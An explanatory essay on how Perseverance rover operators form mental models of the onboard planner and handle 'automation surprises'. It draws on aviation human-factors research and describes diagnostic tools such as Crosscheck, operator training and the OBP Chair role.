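A correct forecast can still mislead the person who reads it. Suppose SSim, the simulator that Perseverance's team runs before uplink, correctly predicts that the rover will skip a set of photographs at 13:00. The reason is that another instrument needs the camera mast until the light has gone, but a planner assumes that the battery is too low and shortens the morning's drive to save energy. The rover still skips the photographs, and it has driven less far.

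This planner has a wrong mental model. A mental model is a person's simplified idea of how a machine works, which they use to explain and predict its behaviour. People with a poor model may also override the machine. Perseverance's planners, for example, could give every activity a single permitted start time, or go back to master sequences. They would understand the resulting timetable, but the rover would waste the time and energy that the team built OBP to save.

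### Surprises in the cockpit

Much of the research on this problem comes from aviation. An airliner's automatic flight system has many modes that change how it responds to the same input, and it can switch between some of them by itself. *Automation surprises* (Sarter, Woods and Billings, 1997), a handbook chapter, discusses what happens when the system does something the crew didn't expect, or fails to do something they did.

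*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (1998) summarises evidence that Woods, Sarter and other researchers gathered by talking to pilots and instructors, surveying pilots, collecting incident reports and watching crews fly full missions in simulators. Pilots describing incidents kept asking what the automation was doing, what it would do next and why it had done something. Woods and Sarter extended this list of questions from one in *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, Earl Wiener's three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines.

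Crews generally noticed their misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour rather than the cockpit displays, when it flew past its planned descent point or climbed through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then they might have had little time to recover. Most of these events had no serious consequences, but a few contributed to accidents.

Woods and Sarter found that automation was most likely to surprise its users when three conditions occurred together: it acted without an immediately preceding instruction, the users had gaps in their mental models of it, and it gave them weak feedback about what it was doing and would do next.

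Automation still surprised pilots of more advanced aircraft. Woods and Sarter (1997), in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, collected accounts of surprises from pilots of the Airbus A-320, whose automation had more independence and authority than that of earlier types. In a second paper with the same main title, Sarter and Woods (2000) studied A-320 crews in a simulator. Surprises still occurred, and pilots seemed to have more opportunities to step in late or not at all.

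### When the operators find out hours later

Rover operators ask the same questions as pilots, but at different times:

| Pilot's question | When a rover operator can ask it | What helps to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| What is it doing now? | Only afterwards, as "What did it do?" | The as-run plan |
| What will it do next? | Before uplink | Copilot and SSim |
| Why did it do that? | After downlink | A rerun of the scheduler from the recorded conditions |

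All three of Woods and Sarter's conditions can apply to Perseverance. OBP acts for a whole sol without new instructions, its users have gaps in their mental models, and they get almost no feedback during the sol. Afterwards, though, they get a much fuller record than the short mode labels in a cockpit provide, and they can rerun the scheduling code as often as they like.

Surprises also pose different dangers to pilots and rover operators. A pilot who flies through the assigned altitude may have seconds to take over. Rover operators can't take over in time, so they have to put limits and fault protection in place beforehand. A surprise on Mars usually means they lose an activity, and they can study what happened at a desk.

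They still have limited time, because the next plan is due within hours. Woods and Sarter describe an "escalation principle" in which more unusual situations give people more information to process, so extra work tends to arrive when they are least able to take it on. A planning team that finds an unfamiliar timetable in the morning's telemetry has to explain it and write the new plan in the same shift.

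With an onboard planner, operators also lose a simple test for trouble. Castano and colleagues explain that when a spacecraft runs a fixed sequence, telemetry that matches the prediction gives operators good reason to think all is well. When a planner is in control, a mismatch may only mean that it adapted. They propose comparing what happened with all the outcomes that operators simulated during planning, and letting the engineers responsible for power, heating and data see why the planner made its choices. Perseverance's team can't make the full comparison, because it normally simulates only one sol.

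### Comparing the machine with the user's model

In 2002 the computer scientist John Rushby described a way to search for possible surprises before anyone experiences them. It uses a model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach. The method works like this:

1. The analyst describes the machine as a set of states, with rules for how each event moves it from one state to another.
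2. The analyst describes the user's mental model in the same way, usually with fewer states.
3. The analyst specifies which state of the user's model should correspond to each state of the machine.
4. The checker applies every possible series of events to both descriptions and looks for a point where they no longer correspond.
5. If it finds one, it prints the events that led there. The analyst can then propose a change to the machine, its display or the training, and run the check again.

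Rushby applied model checking to the autopilot of the MD-88 airliner after a crew flew through their assigned altitude. The pilots expected the autopilot to level off because they had armed it to do so. But the autopilot disarmed that setting when it began to level off, and it cancelled the levelling off when the captain then changed the rate of climb.

In an invented example, a rover activity in OBP can be unscheduled, scheduled, vetoed, running, finished or failed. An operator thinks of it as waiting, running or over, and assumes that a veto means it is over. The checker would examine at most 6 × 3 = 18 combinations. It would report a mismatch as soon as the Plan Controller vetoed the activity, because OBP builds a new timetable after a veto and may still schedule the activity later in the sol. An operator who learned of the veto from an afternoon relay pass might add the activity to the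 next plan, causing the rover to do it twice.

Checking OBP as a whole would be much harder. Thirty activities with six states each have about 2 × 10²³ combinations, before counting battery charge and temperature, which can take any value within a range. Analysts would have to check small parts or simplify heavily. They would also need to find out what operators believe, which may vary from one operator to another. The method shows that a surprise is possible, but not how often it will happen.

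### A planner less clever than expected

Drawing on the Perseverance team's experience, Hazelrig and colleagues report that a person might expect the rover to choose start times that save heating or time awake, and be surprised by how "dumb" the system is. They tell users that nine times out of ten an activity will start as early as its constraints allow, even when that wastes energy. They give this as a rule for training and don't say whether anyone measured it.

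Suppose a drive may start at any time between 10:00 and 14:00, and the wheel motors need 60 minutes of heating for a 10:00 start but 30 minutes for a noon start. In an example plan from Agrawal and colleagues, this heating draws up to 253 watts. Starting at 10:00 would therefore use up to about 127 watt-hours more than starting at noon, enough for over half an hour of driving by the Curiosity study's rule of thumb.

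An operator who thinks the rover will choose the best time in its four-hour window will forecast the drive for about noon. One who knows that the planner usually takes the first permitted time will more accurately forecast 10:00, and will move the start of the window to noon if energy matters more than time. Hazelrig and colleagues recommend that ground software narrow such windows automatically.

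Operators had more trouble with OBP's hidden heating workarounds, which could make the rover seem to break the laws of physics, than with activities starting early. An operator can learn from a few sols of telemetry that activities start early, but would find it much harder to work out from the same telemetry a hidden correction that depends on temperature and on whether the rover is asleep.

Hazelrig and colleagues report that experienced operators usually found command errors easy to recognise and correct, while failures of the new system were less familiar and harder to correct. These failures could shake people's confidence, and the team tolerated this only because the benefits were large. The team had little confidence in the heating at first, and its criteria at rollout meant it would probably return to master sequences if the heating behaved even slightly strangely in flight.

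### What the anomaly reports count

Waldram reports that the whole mission filed 159 anomaly reports between October 2023 and March 2025. Of these, 25 concerned Simple Planner, including the six about activity failures. Operators had caught far more problems on the ground, including in SSim, than on the rover.

By 29 January 2025 the rover had carried out 7,810 requested activities under OBP, so the six reported failures amount to roughly one in 1,300. This rate differs from a rate of surprises in several ways.

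People file an anomaly report when something seems wrong, not whenever they are surprised. The early dust-devil film pleased the scientists, so nobody had a reason to report it. A report can also describe a failure whose cause the engineers understood at once. Waldram cast what he calls a "wide net", counting anything connected with the new way of working, so some of the 25 may have little to do with the planner's decisions.

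The 159 reports aren't a useful denominator either, because they cover everything from instruments to ground software. More problems with an unrelated instrument would lower Simple Planner's share of the reports without making the planner any easier to understand. Waldram doesn't give a comparable count for the period when Perseverance ran on master sequences.

The team would have to measure surprises directly. Before opening the telemetry, operators could write down which activities they expected to have run, and roughly when. They could then mark each difference they couldn't explain within, say, ten minutes. At 18 requested activities a sol, 100 sols would give 1,800 expectations to check. The team could also see whether the surprises came mostly from heating, start times or something else.

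### Crosscheck

When Copilot can't fit an activity into the ground timetable, COCPIT gives the planner a link to Crosscheck, a tool that explains why. Agrawal and colleagues describe the two stages Crosscheck uses to find the reason.

Crosscheck first looks for the earliest point in the priority order at which the failed activity could no longer fit. Suppose the activity is 24th in order of priority. Crosscheck runs the scheduler with only the top half of the activities and the failed one. If the failed activity fits, the conflict comes from further down the list. Otherwise, it comes from the top half. Crosscheck keeps halving the range and needs about five runs instead of up to 24.

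The search depends on the scheduler never moving an activity after placing it, a restriction that otherwise makes OBP's timetables worse. The first 12 placements are therefore the same whether or not another 12 follow. If the failed activity has no room after 12 placements, later placements will hardly ever make room for it. The main exceptions are activities that depend on others or need the rover in a particular state, such as having the drill stowed. Crosscheck applies those constraints only once the trial plan includes all the higher-priority activities that could satisfy them.

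The second stage identifies the constraints in conflict. If no start time satisfies all the activity's constraints, Crosscheck tests them one by one, then in pairs, then in threes, until it finds the smallest group that no start time satisfies.

For example, suppose a 40-minute observation has to start between 10:00 and 11:00. It can't overlap a relay pass from 10:50 to 11:10, so it has to start by 10:10 or wait until 11:10. It also has to follow a drive that ends at 10:20. Any two of these constraints leave some possible start times, but all three together leave none.

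The planners can't move the relay pass, but they can let the observation start as late as 11:10 or have the drive end by 10:10. Yelamanchili and colleagues also distinguish constraints that planners can realistically change, such as an activity's time window, from those they can't, such as relay pass times. In realistic plans, Crosscheck never had to combine more than three constraints.

If the constraints leave some possible times, the activity failed for another reason, such as too little battery charge, too much power in use at once, or heating that would have to start when the heater isn't allowed to run. Energy shortages rarely have a single cause, so Crosscheck lists everything that has used energy up to that time, starting with the largest user. A planner may then find that warming the wheel motors used far more than any of the scientists' observations.

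Crosscheck's developers tested it with science planners every week during development. They report that planners could usually see what to change from the tool's notes alone, but they don't say how many planners took part or how often the planners' conclusions were right. Some terms confused people without a scheduling background, and users needed to know that Copilot places activities in order of priority.

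The tool as described in 2020 had other limits. Its list of energy users could include activities from before the battery was last full, though these could not have caused a later shortage. It explained one timetable at a time, so it couldn't show a planner that an activity would fit if the sol went as predicted but not if the drive ran ten minutes late. It showed users which constraints conflicted but didn't propose a specific change.

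### Flight school and the OBP Chair

The team prepared people as well as software for the change. From February to May 2023, the Simple Planner developers met with the instrument teams every week to work out what would change for them. Waldram reports that more than 150 staff took part in "Flight School" that July, a series of seven live sessions with over ten hours of material. The sessions covered the basics of Simple Planner, planning with constraints, preparing commands, reading telemetry and dealing with anomalies. The team recorded them for people who joined later.

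Staff also practised building plans with the ground tools in seven tabletop exercises between April and September. In a longer rehearsal in August, they sent plans to a test vehicle on Earth with a flight-type computer and used the results of its first sol to plan the next. Waldram says the rehearsal met its training objectives, which included understanding how the new method differed from master sequences, but does not say how anyone tested that understanding.

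For about six months, a specialist called the OBP Chair took part in both planning and telemetry analysis. The Chair knew how OBP scheduled and ran activities, so planners could ask about puzzling timetables. The Chair also checked OBP's new files and tools and produced the as-run plan. The team designed the role to be temporary, and engineers in other roles later took over its duties.

The team gave scientists a shorter explanation. OBP might change the times of their activities, but they still controlled the content and set the window in which each activity could run. This is accurate and easy to remember, but it omits that widening a window will often move an observation to its earliest and coldest hour, so scientists needed to learn that separately.

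Hazelrig and colleagues also advise showing users the system's biases, such as the cautious power model, so that they can work with them.

Waldram says people came to trust the system after operators got used to constraints, developers checked that the ground tools encoded them correctly, and the mission team saw the savings in time and energy. These all happened during a staged release, so it isn't possible to tell how much each contributed.

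### Interviews with Mars operators

In their 2021 study, Chan and colleagues wanted to know how people on a rover team convey their intentions to one another, so that designers could help them do the same with a more autonomous spacecraft. The study's subtitle mentions "operational trust", but the researchers did not measure whether operators trusted an onboard planner.

Researchers interviewed ten operators by video for 45 to 90 minutes each, about ten hours in all. Four had worked only on Curiosity, and six had worked on both Curiosity and Perseverance. Seven were veterans of Mars missions, and nine worked at JPL. Seven had coordinating roles and five did engineering work; some did both.

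The researchers transcribed the interviews, picked out notable moments and grouped them by theme, keeping a pattern only if more than three experiences shared it. They ended up with 14 functions that people perform during planning, in three groups:

| Group | What these people do | Share of quotations |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge builders | Help scientists and engineers understand each other | 40% |
| Efficiency optimizers | Keep the team focused on priorities and deadlines | 31% |
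| Corporate knowledge gluers | Keep everyone informed, including people returning to a shift | 28% |

The unrounded percentages are consistent with 89 quotations, split 36, 28 and 25. Because there are so few quotations and most participants had coordinating roles, the shares are weak evidence of how important each group is to a mission. The interviews also took place more than two years before OBP took control of Perseverance, so none of the participants could describe working with it in flight.

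Chan and colleagues found that scientists start with rough intentions and make them more precise as they compare possible plans, learn what resources they have and negotiate with colleagues. Chan and colleagues criticise planning research for assuming that people can state exactly what they want at the outset.

After several years of building the planning tools, Hazelrig and colleagues came close to the opposite view, that users already know what they want and the difficulty is getting them to say so early. The two accounts may describe different decisions. A scientist who wants a picture of a rock under a low sun can give that time window on the first day, but may not know whether the picture matters more than a longer drive until the team has seen a plan in which only one of them fits. OBP needs both the time window and the priority before uplink, because it uses the priorities to decide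 what to leave out.

Chan and colleagues suggest that operators will trust a system more if it analyses risks accurately and explains them clearly, but they didn't test this. They also expected missions to need specialists who could mediate between scientists and the onboard software, much as the OBP Chair later did. They said tools should simplify these specialists' work so that the team doesn't depend on one person.

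### Teaching the algorithm or hiding it

The Perseverance developers disagree about how much operators should know. Agrawal and colleagues built Crosscheck partly to help users form a model of how the scheduler behaves. Hazelrig and colleagues prefer to have the tools handle problems automatically where possible, as COCPIT does with brittle activities.

A simple concept took a seminar to teach, and a complicated one also required more automation in the tools. Operations leads needed time to see for themselves how the system worked, and they could absorb only so much change at once. Aviation had the same difficulty. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that they didn't have enough time to teach new systems, and airlines taught pilots a few basic modes and left them to learn the rest on the job.

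The case against hiding the algorithm also comes from aviation. Automation can silently compensate for a problem such as ice on a wing until the automation reaches its limit, and the crew then has to take over an aircraft that is already hard to control. On Mars, a helper activity could hide a weakening heater for longer by compensating for its slower warm-ups. When the rover then lost an observation, operators who had never learned why the helper was there would find it harder to identify the cause.

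Better displays are not enough. Woods and Sarter warn against adding an indicator for each problem, because users then have more to read and may miss what matters. They also argue that users who can see what the automation is doing need a way to influence it without taking over completely. On Perseverance, a complete takeover would mean returning to master sequences. Time windows, priorities and manual overrides in COCPIT let planners correct a single activity while leaving the rest to OBP.

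Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, says research on remedies for surprises has taken two fundamentally different approaches. One measures an individual's understanding against a correct standard. The other studies how people and machines make sense of events together, with the necessary knowledge spread among them. Flight School fits the first approach better, and putting an OBP Chair in the planning room fits the second.

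Nobody appears to have compared the two policies on Perseverance, and the team used both at once. The better choice probably depends on the rule. Every planner can learn that activities usually start as early as permitted and that OBP considers them in order of priority, and both rules are useful every day. Few planners would benefit from learning how OBP corrects for a heater that changes controllers when the rover falls asleep, so an automatic safeguard makes more sense there. Planners should still be able to see the safeguard on the timeline and find out why the software added it.

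The time needed for training supports this division. An extra two-hour session for 150 people takes 300 hours. If an unexplained event occupies five engineers for two eight-hour days, a total of 80 hours, the session has to prevent about four such events to save as much time as it takes. Teaching the same material to ten specialists takes 20 hours and would save more time than that at the first event, as long as a specialist was on shift when it happened.

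Perseverance has been able to rely on people who know the algorithm because the algorithm's developers stayed. Hazelrig and colleagues say that Gaines, Reich and Waldram were still on the project in 2025, although work on OBP's flight software had ended. They also say the mission's systems engineers had no backup. If those people leave, their successors will have the recorded lessons, Crosscheck and the diagnostic tools, but may have nobody to ask when the rover does something these don't explain.
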